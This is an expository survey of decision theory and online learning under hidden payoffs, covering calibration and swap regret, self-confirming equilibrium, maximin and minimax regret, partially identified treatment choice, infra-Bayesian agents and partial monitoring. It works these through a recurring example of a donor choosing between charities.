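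Following a forecaster with a good average score can still earn less than ignoring the forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, it rains on half of the days, and a forecaster states either 0 or 1 and is right 80 per cent of the time. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50 per cent. Suppose a user bets each day on rain or no rain. A bet on rain wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, while a bet on no rain wins 0.1 if it stays dry and loses 0.9 if it rains. Following the forecaster earns an average of 0.3 a day, and always betting on rain earns 0.4.

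These results don't require users to observe their own utility. Suppose that charity A works in wet years and charity B in dry ones, that half of all years are wet, and that a weather office publishes forecasts and records the rainfall. The donor reads the forecasts but never checks the weather, and receives only thank-you notes. If the office correctly forecasts a 20 per cent chance of rain in half of the years and 80 per cent in the others, she gives to B in the first group and to A in the second, and her donations do an average of 0.6 units of good a year. If the office instead forecasts 40 and 60 per cent in those years, as in Hu and Wu's example, she always gives to A, because both forecasts are above 1/3, the point at which she switches from B to A. Her average then falls to 0.5. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not would act the same on either set of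 forecasts and lose nothing.

Someone has to observe the rain, but the office can then correct its forecasts without knowing the donor's utilities, and the donor can rely on the forecasts without any payoff feedback.

### U-calibration and swap regret

These users need less than calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues define a forecaster's *U-calibration* error as the largest shortfall of any user with bounded utility, again compared with acting on the overall frequency. Their randomized method keeps the expected U-calibration error over T days to the order of √T. No forecaster can guarantee a calibration error that small, because calibration error must grow at least as fast as T^0.528 in the worst case.

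However, the U-calibration error can be zero even when a user could do better by reinterpreting the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 25 per cent before every dry day and 75 per cent before every wet one. All users do at least as well as they would with the overall frequency, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a user scored on how close their guesses are to the truth would do better by replacing every 25 with 0 and every 75 with 100. *Swap regret* measures this kind of loss as the most a user could have gained by replacing each action, wherever they took it, with some other action. Hu and Wu report Foster and Vohra's result that forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when no user who trusts them has any swap regret.

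*Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) asked whether protecting every user against swap regret means accepting the slow rates at which calibration error shrinks. Hu and Wu show that it doesn't. They measure how much any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if someone corrected the forecasts to the true frequencies, and their method reduces this gain to the order of log T/√T per day over T days. The standard calibration error cannot shrink that fast in the worst case, because it also counts errors that change nobody's decision. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) describes a still weaker condition, *decision calibration*, that is enough for a given group of users. It requires each user's estimates of every action's payoff to be right on average over the occasions when the user takes a particular action.

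For events with K possible outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues keep the worst expected shortfall to the order of K√T. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (2024) improves this to the order of √(KT) and proves a matching lower limit. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) points out that some users could do much better than this by running their own learning algorithm, and asks whether one forecaster could give every user the best possible rate. *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (2026) makes substantial progress towards this. Its forecaster limits every user's expected shortfall to 4√(KT), and to the order of log T for users whose losses vary smoothly with the forecast. The guarantee holds for each user separately, and doesn't limit the expected shortfall of whichever user turns out to be unluckiest.

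These guarantees are also hard to check from a finite record. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who never states the same number twice. With hindsight, a user could replace each forecast with the outcome that followed it, so the record shows a large swap regret however long it is. They prove that no measure of calibration can both approach zero on long records of calibrated forecasts and limit the swap regret of users who respond exactly to each forecast. They solve this by having users round the forecasts before acting on them.

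### Competence without a model

If good forecasts can lead to good choices, one can also ask whether good choices require good forecasts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that they do for agents that are competent at many different goals. Their agent sees the full state of its environment and receives goals made up of as many as n steps. For every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can watch how it responds to different goals can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

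√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. One is for the action to lead to the target state at most k times in a certain number of tries, and the other is for it to do so more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them, so a competent agent's choice shows which it treats as more likely. Repeating this with different values of k shows where the agent switches, which gives an estimate of P. If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, goals of 51 steps determine P to within 0.1, and goals of 5,001 steps to within 0.01.

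In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But they also prove that an agent optimal only for goals about the next state need not contain such a model.

Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with Savage's, which can fit probabilities and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. Savage's probabilities describe the agent's preferences and need not match the world. Richens and colleagues can draw conclusions about the world because they assume the agent succeeds in it.

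*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to agents that see states only through observations and may act randomly, provided that δ is below 1/2. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, which can then achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and notes that if the goals concern observations instead of hidden states, an optimal agent does not need to know the hidden world. If all states look the same, an agent cannot have learned their probabilities from its observations, so either it was lucky or its designer knew them.

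### Two hypotheses that predict the same note

The donor is in this position. Both of her hypotheses predict the thank-you note with certainty, so her probability for A stays at 0.7 forever. She predicts every note correctly, so she is perfectly calibrated, and her log loss and prediction regret are both zero. But if B is the charity that works, she loses 0.5 units of good every year by giving to A, or 50 units in a century.

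The same is true whenever two hypotheses give every observation the same probability whatever the agent does, because no observation can then change the ratio of their probabilities. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the probabilities of all possible observations determine it. For a donor who receives only notes, which charity works is not identified.

Hidden payoffs alone don't cause this problem. If the donor also reads one independent review a year, the probability she assigns to the correct hypothesis about which charity works approaches 1, and she ends up giving to that charity even though no review reports what her gifts achieved. An agent can learn to choose well by checking hypotheses against observations if the hypotheses that recommend different acts also predict different observations.

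### Self-confirming equilibrium

Sometimes two hypotheses predict different observations only after an action that the agent never takes. Game theorists study such cases using the concept of *self-confirming equilibrium*, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. A *Nash equilibrium* instead requires each player's strategy to be best against what the others would actually do.

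Suppose a farmer can keep his harvest or send it to a merchant, who can then pay him or cheat him. The first number in each cell is the farmer's payoff and the second is the merchant's.

| | Merchant would pay | Merchant would cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer keeps the harvest | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Farmer sends the harvest | 1, 1 | 0, 0.5 |

The merchant would pay, since honesty earns her more. But the farmer thinks she would cheat with probability 0.8, so he expects 0.2 from sending the harvest and keeps the harvest instead. He gets 0.5 every year, as he predicted, and never learns that sending it would have given him 1. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the farmer would do better to send the harvest, given how the merchant would actually act.

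The farmer at least knows what his own choice earns. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (2015), by Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, shows why this can matter when players dislike not knowing the relevant probabilities. If players observe their own payoffs, they learn what the strategy they keep playing yields, while the alternatives remain uncertain. The more they dislike this uncertainty, the less attractive the alternatives become, so the set of self-confirming equilibria grows.

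Suppose the farmer thinks the probability of cheating could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If he settles on 0.4, sending the harvest is worth 0.6, so he sends it. If he judges each action by its worst case, sending is worth only 0.2, so he prefers his usual option, which is worth 0.5.

After decades of giving to B, the donor knows no more about what B achieves than she did at the start, so she is still as uncertain about B as about A. Battigalli and his co-authors' argument for staying with a familiar strategy therefore does not apply when payoffs are hidden.

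### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a criterion that would force the farmer to experiment. Like logical induction, it is meant for agents that cannot work out every consequence of what they know. The agent faces one decision after another and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1 each time. Before each decision it also states an estimate of the reward it will get. A *hypothesis* recommends an option and promises a reward. The criterion has two conditions:

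1. In the long run, the agent's estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to test it by following its recommendation on some occasions. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its record, the sum of rₜ minus the promised reward over these tests, falls without limit.

In the farmer's case, one hypothesis recommends sending the harvest and predicts a reward of 1. The farmer estimates 0.5, so he has to test the hypothesis. The merchant pays each time, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the farmer is no longer allowed to reject it. His estimate has to rise to 1, and by the first condition his average reward has to rise with it, so he ends up sending the harvest almost every year.

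Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar argument for bets on remote binary digits of π. The agent can take either a known reward or the value of a digit it has no time to calculate. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, an agent that satisfies the criterion learns to bet on the digit when the known reward is below 1/2 and to take the known reward when it is above 1/2. More generally, if the agent always has an option that guarantees a certain minimum reward, it learns to get at least that much on average.

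Both conditions compare an estimate or a promise with the reward received, so an agent that receives no information about its rewards cannot apply either. Even if an outsider who knew the rewards applied the conditions for her, the donor could not be sure of meeting them. Suppose one hypothesis recommends A and promises 1. If A works, the reward meets that promise in every test, so the donor's estimates must rise to 1. If B works, no gift yields a reward above 0.5, so estimates near 1 violate the first condition. Since she receives the same notes in both cases, her estimates must also be the same, and no rule for choosing gifts and estimates satisfies the criterion in both states. She could replace the missing rewards with her own expected values of 0.7 for A and 0.15 for B, but she would then be testing each promise only against her prior.

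## Dominance, maximin and minimax regret

Nothing the donor observes can support or undermine her prior, but several criteria of rationality don't require a prior. They use only a list of the possible states and the utility of each gift in each state, so an agent can apply them even if it never observes its payoffs.

### Admissibility

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. An option is *admissible* if no other available option dominates it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance. The difficulty is choosing among the admissible options.

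None of the donor's three gifts dominates another. The mixed fund does less good than charity A if A works but more if B works, and it does more good than charity B if A works but less if B works. However, the donor can toss a fair coin and give to A on heads and to B on tails. This does an average of 0.5 units of good if A works and 0.25 if B works, while the mixed fund does 0.4 and 0.1. The coin toss dominates the mixed fund, so the fund is inadmissible. More generally, if she gives to A with probability q and to B otherwise, she can expect to do q units of good if A works and 0.5 × (1 − q) if B works. Any q from 0.4 to 0.8 dominates the fund.

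This argument doesn't require a probability that A works, but the donor must average over the coin's results. When the coin picks the wrong charity, the mixed fund would have done more good. If she counted the coin's result as part of the state, nothing would dominate the fund.

### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, proved that admissibility is connected to Bayes-optimality under a prior. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, give the simplest version: with finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible option is Bayes-optimal for some prior, and every option that is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every state positive probability is admissible.

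To see why, we can plot each gift as a point, with the good it does if A works on the horizontal axis and the good it does if B works on the vertical axis. Charity A is at (1, 0), charity B at (0, 0.5) and the mixed fund at (0.4, 0.1). By randomizing between gifts, the donor can reach any point in the triangle with these three corners. The admissible points are those on the edge from A to B, because every other point in the triangle is worse in both states than some point on that edge.

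For a prior p that A works, all points with the same expected utility lie on a straight line, p · x + (1 − p) · y = c. The best option is where the highest such line touches the triangle. This is at A or B, depending on whether p is above or below 1/3. When p is 1/3, the line runs along the edge between A and B, so every mixture of the two is Bayes-optimal. In general, the set of achievable points is convex, so a line (or a plane, with more states) touches it at each admissible point, and the slope of that line gives the prior.

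The theorem needs further conditions when there are infinitely many states. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) proves a version for a compact state space, which is roughly one that is bounded and contains its limits. The expected loss of every option must also vary continuously with the state, and the set of achievable losses must include its lower boundary. The Bayes-optimal options then form an *essentially complete class*, which means that for any other option, some Bayes-optimal option is at least as good in every state. Duanmu and Roy note that without such conditions, admissible options may not be Bayes-optimal for any ordinary prior.

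The converse can fail. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) points out that a Bayes-optimal option may be inadmissible unless it is the only best option for its prior. For example, a donor who is certain that A works would be indifferent between A and a charity that does just as much good if A works but also does some good if B works. A is Bayes-optimal for her, although the other charity dominates it.

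According to the theorem, a donor who refuses to state a prior but avoids dominated options still chooses as if she had one. This is much weaker than Savage's conclusion, because the theorem covers one decision problem at a time, and the prior that fits her choice in one problem need not fit her choice in the next. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one prior to another. Always giving to A, always giving to B and every mixture of the two are all admissible.

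### Maximin

The *maximin* criterion selects the option with the best worst case. If the donor has to choose one of the three gifts, the worst cases are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for the mixed fund, so maximin selects the fund, although it is not the best choice under any prior. If she can randomize, she should give to A with probability q and to B otherwise, with q chosen so that the expected good is the same in both states. Solving q = 0.5 × (1 − q) gives q = 1/3, and she can then expect to do 1/3 of a unit of good in either state.

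The case for maximin is that this guarantee holds even if the donor's beliefs about the charities are wrong. Maximin is also the natural rule against an opponent who knows the donor's policy and picks the worst state for her. The guarantee covers only the average over the coin's results, since the whole gift still goes to one charity. But if she can divide her money, and the good done is proportional to the amount given, she can give a third to A and the rest to B and be sure of the 1/3.

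The main objection to maximin is that it is too cautious. Suppose charity B could do only 0.01 units of good, instead of 0.5. To equalize the expected good in the two states, the donor would have to give to B about 99 per cent of the time, although A could do a hundred times as much good. The less B can achieve, the more often she has to support it. If she also thinks it possible that neither charity works, every gift does no good in the worst case, so maximin permits any of them, even the mixed fund, although her choice still matters in the other states.

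### Minimax regret

*Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the donor cannot randomize, the largest regrets are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.6 for the mixed fund, so she should give to A. If she can randomize, giving to A with probability q and to B otherwise, her expected regret is 1 − q if A works and 0.5q if B works. The larger of these is smallest when q is 2/3, where both equal 1/3.

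| Criterion | Probability of giving to A | Expected good if A works | Expected good if B works | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Expected utility, prior for A above 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Expected utility, prior for A below 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Minimax regret avoids both problems that make maximin look too cautious. If neither charity works, every gift has a regret of zero, so adding this possibility doesn't change the choice. If B could do only 0.01 units of good, the donor would give to A about 99 per cent of the time. Manski defends the rule on the grounds that regret measures how much worse the decision is because the agent doesn't know the true state.

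The main objection to minimax regret is that its choices depend on irrelevant options. Suppose a new charity, C, does 1.5 units of good in the state where B works, but 3 units of harm in the state where A works.

| Gift | Regret if A works | Regret if B works | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Charity B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Charity C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed fund | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

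Under minimax regret, the donor should now give to B with certainty, because every mixture has a largest expected regret above 1. Before C existed, she should have given to A with probability 2/3, even though she never gives to C and neither A nor B has changed. Under maximin, she should still give to A with probability 1/3, and a Bayesian with a prior of 0.7 still gives to A.

A defender could reply that C is relevant because it shows how much good the donor forgoes if B works. But C adds the same amount, 1 unit, to the regret of both A and B in that state. A is still better than B by 1 unit in one state and worse by 0.5 in the other, so it is hard to see why C should reverse the choice between them. The donor could leave C off the list as too harmful to consider, but she would then need a rule for which options to list, and minimax regret doesn't include one.

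A Bayesian can object that both criteria make the donor act as if her confidence in A depended on how much good B can do, which is no evidence about which charity works. With the original three gifts, their recommendations are Bayes-optimal only for a prior of exactly 1/3. If B could do only 0.01 units of good, their recommendations would be Bayes-optimal only for a prior of about 0.01.

### Treatments whose effects the data only bound

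Econometricians use these criteria for a less extreme problem than the donor's. Doctors see how their patients fare, but not how the same patients would have fared under another treatment. Observing more patients does not reveal these missing outcomes, so the data may only narrow a treatment's average effect to a range, in which case the effect is *partially identified*.

Manski's example is a choice between keeping patients under surveillance and treating them aggressively. Suppose 60 per cent of past patients were under surveillance and 70 per cent of them survived, while the other 40 per cent were treated aggressively and 50 per cent of them survived. Doctors may have treated the sickest patients aggressively, so these survival rates do not show which treatment is better. If everyone had been under surveillance, between 42 per cent (0.6 × 0.7) and 82 per cent would have survived, depending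 on what would have happened to the 40 per cent who were treated aggressively. By the same reasoning, between 20 and 80 per cent would have survived if everyone had been treated aggressively.

Maximin compares the lower bounds, 0.42 and 0.20, and selects surveillance for everyone. Minimax regret compares the possible losses. Surveillance for everyone could cost 0.80 − 0.42 = 0.38 in survival, and aggressive treatment for everyone could cost 0.82 − 0.20 = 0.62. If all patients must receive the same treatment, minimax regret also selects surveillance. But if a planner can divide the patients, Manski's formula for the share who should receive treatment B is

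(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

where L and U are the lower and upper bounds for each treatment. Here 38 per cent should receive aggressive treatment, and the largest possible loss falls from 0.38 to 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.24. For the donor, whose bounds are 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 0.5 for B, the formula gives B a share of 1/3, as before.

When everyone must receive the same treatment, minimax regret always selects the treatment whose bounds have the higher midpoint, here 0.62 against 0.50. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (September 2026) derives a similar midpoint rule for policies that take each person's characteristics into account.

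Further assumptions can narrow the bounds. In another of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put the survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the three groups of patients respond alike, the rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Manski warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. He also admits that a criterion can show only that a choice among undominated policies is reasonable, not that it is optimal.

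### When the bounds themselves are uncertain

Real studies have limited samples, so planners must also estimate the bounds. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies a planner who chooses what share of a population should receive a new policy. The data follow a normal distribution, and the policy's effect could be positive or negative under some of the possible distributions.

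They prove that every decision rule is then admissible, even one that adopts the policy only when the results look bad. When the data cannot determine the sign of the effect, adopting the policy more often helps if the effect is positive and hurts if it is negative. A rule that dominated another would therefore have to adopt the policy exactly as often as the other in all these cases, and with normally distributed data no different rule does. The donor's choice between A and B has the same structure, since every q from 0 to 1 is admissible. Dominance excluded the mixed fund only because that fund was a third, inferior option.

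Maximin does little better. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, keeping the status quo regardless of the data is a maximin rule. They note that Savage criticised maximin for this pessimism in 1951.

Minimax regret does use the data. Suppose a study in one country estimates a policy's effect there as Y, with a standard error of σ, and the effect in the planner's own country may differ from the true effect in the first country by up to k. If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25 standard errors, the planner should adopt the policy whenever Y is positive. Above this threshold, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and all those in a broad class sometimes give the policy to only part of the population. One of them, which Stoye had found in 2012, adopts the policy for a share

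Φ(Y / √(2k²/π − σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Yata extended this work to a wider class of problems in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021), and recommends minimax regret when a prior is hard to form.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer a rule that hedges less often. Under this rule, the share of the population given the policy rises in a straight line from 0 at Y = −ρ to 1 at Y = ρ, for a suitable number ρ. If σ is 1 and k is 2, ρ is about 1.88. When Y is 1, the share is 79 per cent under Stoye's rule and 77 per cent under the straight-line rule. When Y is 2, the shares are 95 and 100 per cent. The largest expected regret is 1 under both rules and about 1.05 under the rule that follows the sign of Y. Hedging reduces the largest expected regret only slightly in this case, so a planner who finds it awkward to treat people differently could reasonably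 do without it.

These results assume normal data with a known variance. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, justify similar rules for large samples of other kinds of data. The usual approach lets the sample grow while k stays the same, but sampling error then disappears and too many rules count as optimal. They instead let k shrink at the same rate as the standard error, so that sampling error and k both still matter in the limit. If a dataset is so large that only k matters, they recommend treating the estimate as exact and adopting the policy for a share (Y + k)/(2k) of the population, or for nobody if this is negative and everybody if it is above 1.

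Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, combine minimax regret with Bayesian averaging. They use a prior only for quantities that the data can estimate, because the data never update a prior about the rest. They calculate each option's largest regret for each possible value of the estimable quantities, average these regrets across the values, and choose the option with the lowest average.

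In their example, a planner uses 14 randomized trials from various countries to decide whether to offer job training to young people in Germany. Each trial limits how bad or good the effect in Germany could be, and the planner uses the tightest limits. For young men, the lower limit is −0.319 from a US trial and −0.330 from a Brazilian one. If the planner treats the estimates as exact, the possible harm slightly outweighs the possible benefit, and the young men get no training.

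But either trial could give the tighter lower limit, and the average of the higher of two uncertain numbers is greater than the higher of their averages. If both trials had the average standard error of 0.034, the expected lower limit would be about −0.305. This averaging shifts the decision towards training. Both methods recommend training for young women. The limits also depend on how quickly effects can change as populations become less alike. Christensen and colleagues had to allow effects to change ten times as quickly as in an earlier study, because otherwise the trials contradicted one another.

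### Infra-Bayesian agents

An agent that follows maximin can plan one response to evidence and then choose another when the evidence arrives. Suppose the donor will again read one newspaper review that is right with probability 0.8. If she plans in advance, her maximin plan is to give to B if the review praises B, and to give to A with probability 5/9 if it praises A. She can then expect to do 4/9 of a unit of good in either state, compared with 1/3 if she ignores the review. But if the review praises A and she applies maximin afresh, she will lower the 5/9 to 1/3, because the review has ruled out neither state.

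*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, is a form of maximin that avoids this inconsistency. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a set of hypotheses and judges each policy by the hypothesis under which it does worst. The agent can still assign ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. After each observation, it multiplies the future utility under each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation. It then adds an *offset*, the utility its plan would have contributed had it observed something else.

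We can apply this to the donor by including in each history the good she does, even though she never observes it. If the review praises A, the weight is 0.8 for "A works" and 0.2 for "B works". The offset for "A works" is 0, because she would have given to B if the review had praised B. The offset for "B works" is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If she now gives to A with probability a, the values for "A works" and "B works" are 0.8a and 0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − a) + 0.4, respectively. The lower of the two is highest when a is 5/9, so she keeps to her plan.

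Aryal and colleagues built a small agent of this kind for repeated choices in an environment whose state does not change. When some of the uncertainty had no known probabilities, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard reinforcement learning agents. It also chose the best policy in Newcomb's problem. The method is designed for good worst-case performance, so the result does not show how the agent would do on average.

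The designer still has to decide which hypotheses to include. If one of them is that neither charity works, every policy again has a worst case of zero, with or without the review.

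## Cumulative regret when payoffs are hidden

Maximin and minimax regret are rules for making a single choice or plan. Over many rounds, one can also require the average shortfall to shrink towards zero, as regret bounds usually guarantee. Learning theorists have worked out when an agent that never sees its payoffs can achieve this, at least in repeated games with finitely many actions and outcomes.

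### Partial monitoring

In each round of a *partial monitoring* game, the learner picks an action while the environment picks an outcome. One table gives the learner's loss L(a, o) for action a and outcome o, and another gives the signal H(a, o) that the learner sees. The learner knows both tables from the start but sees neither the outcome nor the loss.

The donor's problem has this form if we count the loss from a gift as 1 minus its utility.

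| Gift | Loss if A works | Loss if B works | Signal if A works | Signal if B works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 0 | 1 | note | note |
| Charity B | 1 | 0.5 | note | note |
| Mixed fund | 0.6 | 0.9 | note | note |

Here the outcome is which charity works in a given year. Partial monitoring allows the outcome to change from year to year, so the state is now the whole sequence of outcomes. The theory assumes that the learner's actions do not affect later outcomes, although they do in most of reinforcement learning.

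Regret after T rounds compares the learner with the best single action for the whole sequence:

R_T = Σₜ L(aₜ, oₜ) − minₐ Σₜ L(a, oₜ)

If the same charity works every year, this is the regret we have used so far. If the working charity changes, the standard is less demanding, because the benchmark is someone who knows how often each charity works but must make the same gift every year. A policy's *worst-case regret* is its highest expected regret over all sequences of outcomes.

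### What the signals have to reveal

A learner can choose well without knowing its losses, as long as it knows which action has the lower loss. For example, if a good harvest sometimes adds 0.2 units to the effect of every gift, the donor may never know how much good she did, but the difference between A and B stays the same.

*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) states precisely when signals reveal such differences. Each pair of an action and a signal it can produce has a *signal vector*, with one entry per outcome. The entry is 1 if the action produces that signal under that outcome, and 0 otherwise. The *span* of these vectors is the set of all vectors we can get by multiplying them by numbers and adding the results.

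A game is *globally observable* if, for any two actions that can each be uniquely best, the difference between their rows of losses lies in the span of all the signal vectors. In other words, there are weights w such that, for every outcome o,

L(i, o) − L(j, o) = Σₐ w(a, H(a, o))

The learner can also use these weights to estimate the loss difference. If it chooses each action a with probability pₐ and sees signal σ, then w(a, σ)/pₐ equals the loss difference on average. By averaging this value over many rounds, the learner can find out which action is better.

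*Local observability* is stricter. Two actions are *neighbours* if each is uniquely best for some outcome frequencies and the regions where they are best share a border. The game is locally observable if, for every pair of neighbours, the learner can estimate the difference between their losses using only those two actions and any others that are equally good along the whole border. The learner can then compare the two without trying anything much worse.

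Even detailed signals can fail these tests. In an example from Bartók and colleagues, the first action loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in six possible outcomes respectively, and the second loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The learner sees which outcome occurred, except that it cannot tell the fifth from the sixth. Suppose the first outcome occurs in 45 per cent of rounds, and the rest are either always the fifth or always the sixth. The learner receives the same signals either way, but the first action is better if the rest are the fifth, with an average loss of 3.2 against 3.8, and the second is better if they are the sixth, with 3.25 against 3.75.

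### Four rates of regret

Bartók and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable worst-case regret can grow at only four rates.

| Class | Condition | Worst-case regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best for every outcome | 0 | Buying the same ticket from the cheaper of two sellers |
| Easy | Locally observable | order of √T | Playing slot machines with unknown odds and seeing each win |
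| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | order of T^(2/3) | Setting prices and seeing only whether each customer buys |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | order of T | Matching pennies without ever seeing the other player's coin |

Over 1,000 rounds, √T is about 32 and T^(2/3) is 100, although the actual regret also depends on a constant that differs between games.

The slot machines are easy to compare because the player sees the loss from each play. The pricing game is harder. Suppose a vendor can charge 1, 2 or 3, and each customer has a secret maximum price. A lost sale costs the vendor 1, and a sale below the customer's maximum costs the difference. If 60 per cent of customers have a maximum of 1, 10 per cent a maximum of 2 and 30 per cent a maximum of 3, the average loss is 0.7 at a price of 1 and also at a price of 3. If the percentages are slightly different, the vendor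 has to know how many customers have a maximum of 1 to tell which of these two prices is better. A price of 1 doesn't reveal this because everybody buys, and a price of 3 doesn't because customers with a maximum of 1 or 2 all leave. Only a price of 2 separates those two groups, but its average loss is higher, at 0.9.

No finite game falls between these rates. Antonio Piccolboni and Christian Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that regret grows linearly without global observability and at most on the order of T^(3/4) with it. In 2006, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues lowered the upper bound to T^(2/3) and found a game in which no policy can improve on that rate. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) established the four classes for nearly all games with two outcomes, like the donor's.

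*Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) explains the rates by how much information the learner can gain for a given amount of regret. Suppose uncertainty forces the learner to accept an expected regret of ε in some round. It can then gain information of order ε² in an easy game, but only of order ε³ in a hard game. In general, if the information is of order ε^λ, regret grows like T^(1 − 1/λ), apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of T. The exponent is therefore 1/2 for easy games and 2/3 for hard games. In a hopeless game, the learner can suffer regret without gaining any information, so the exponent is 1.

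When an adversary chooses the outcomes, the theorem of Bartók and colleagues does not cover some games, chiefly those with *degenerate* actions, which are never uniquely best but can tie for best. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, extended it to all finite games. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed a logarithmic factor from the rate for easy games. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves that, for random outcomes, the same four classes apply to *linear* partial monitoring, where losses and signals depend linearly on an unknown quantity, as long as there are finitely many actions. It leaves the case of continuously many actions open. The classification does depend on having finitely many outcomes, since Lattimore shows that with infinitely many, regret can grow with any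 exponent from 1/2 to 1.

### The donor's regret is linear

The donor's game is hopeless. Every gift produces the same note in both states, so the only signal vector is (1, 1), and its span contains only vectors with two equal entries. The loss difference between A and B is (0 − 1, 1 − 0.5) = (−1, 0.5), which is outside that span.

We can also prove directly that no policy keeps her worst-case regret below T/3. Let N_A, N_B and N_M be the expected numbers of years, out of T, in which she gives to A, to B and to the mixed fund. These numbers cannot depend on which charity works, because she sees the same notes either way. If the same charity works every year, her expected regret is

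- N_B + 0.6 · N_M if A works, and
- 0.5 · N_A + 0.4 · N_M if B works.

The weighted average of the two regrets, with weight 1/3 on the first and 2/3 on the second, is (N_A + N_B)/3 + (7/15) · N_M. Since N_A + N_B + N_M = T and 7/15 is more than 1/3, this average is at least T/3. The larger regret is at least the average, so it is also at least T/3.

If she gives to A in two years out of three and to B in the third, her regret is exactly T/3 in both states, so the bound is tight. Over 30 years, every policy risks falling short by at least 10 units of good in one of the states. The proof covers only sequences in which the same charity works every year, but allowing which charity works to change cannot reduce the worst-case regret.

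The weights in the proof amount to a prior of 1/3 that A works. At that prior, gifts to A and B are equally good in expectation. A more confident donor has lower Bayesian regret, but it still grows linearly in T. With a prior of 0.7 that A works, the regret is at least 0.15 · T.

### Adding an audit

Suppose the donor can send a year's gift to an auditor instead of a charity. He finds out which charity works that year, tells her, and keeps the whole gift as his fee. If the same charity works every year, she needs only one audit, and her total regret is never more than 1, however many years she gives.

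If the working charity can change every year, she learns little about the future from one audit. But the audit adds the signal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose span contains every pair of numbers, so the game is now globally observable. The loss difference between A and B is −1 times the first vector plus 0.5 times the second. If she audits a random tenth of the years, she can write down −10 when the auditor finds that A works, 5 when he finds that B does, and 0 in all other years. The average of these entries approaches the average loss difference.

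The game is not locally observable, however. A and B are neighbours because they are equally good if A works in a third of the years, but giving to either reveals nothing. At that border, each charity does an average of 1/3 of a unit of good, while the audit does none. The game is therefore hard, and the best worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3).

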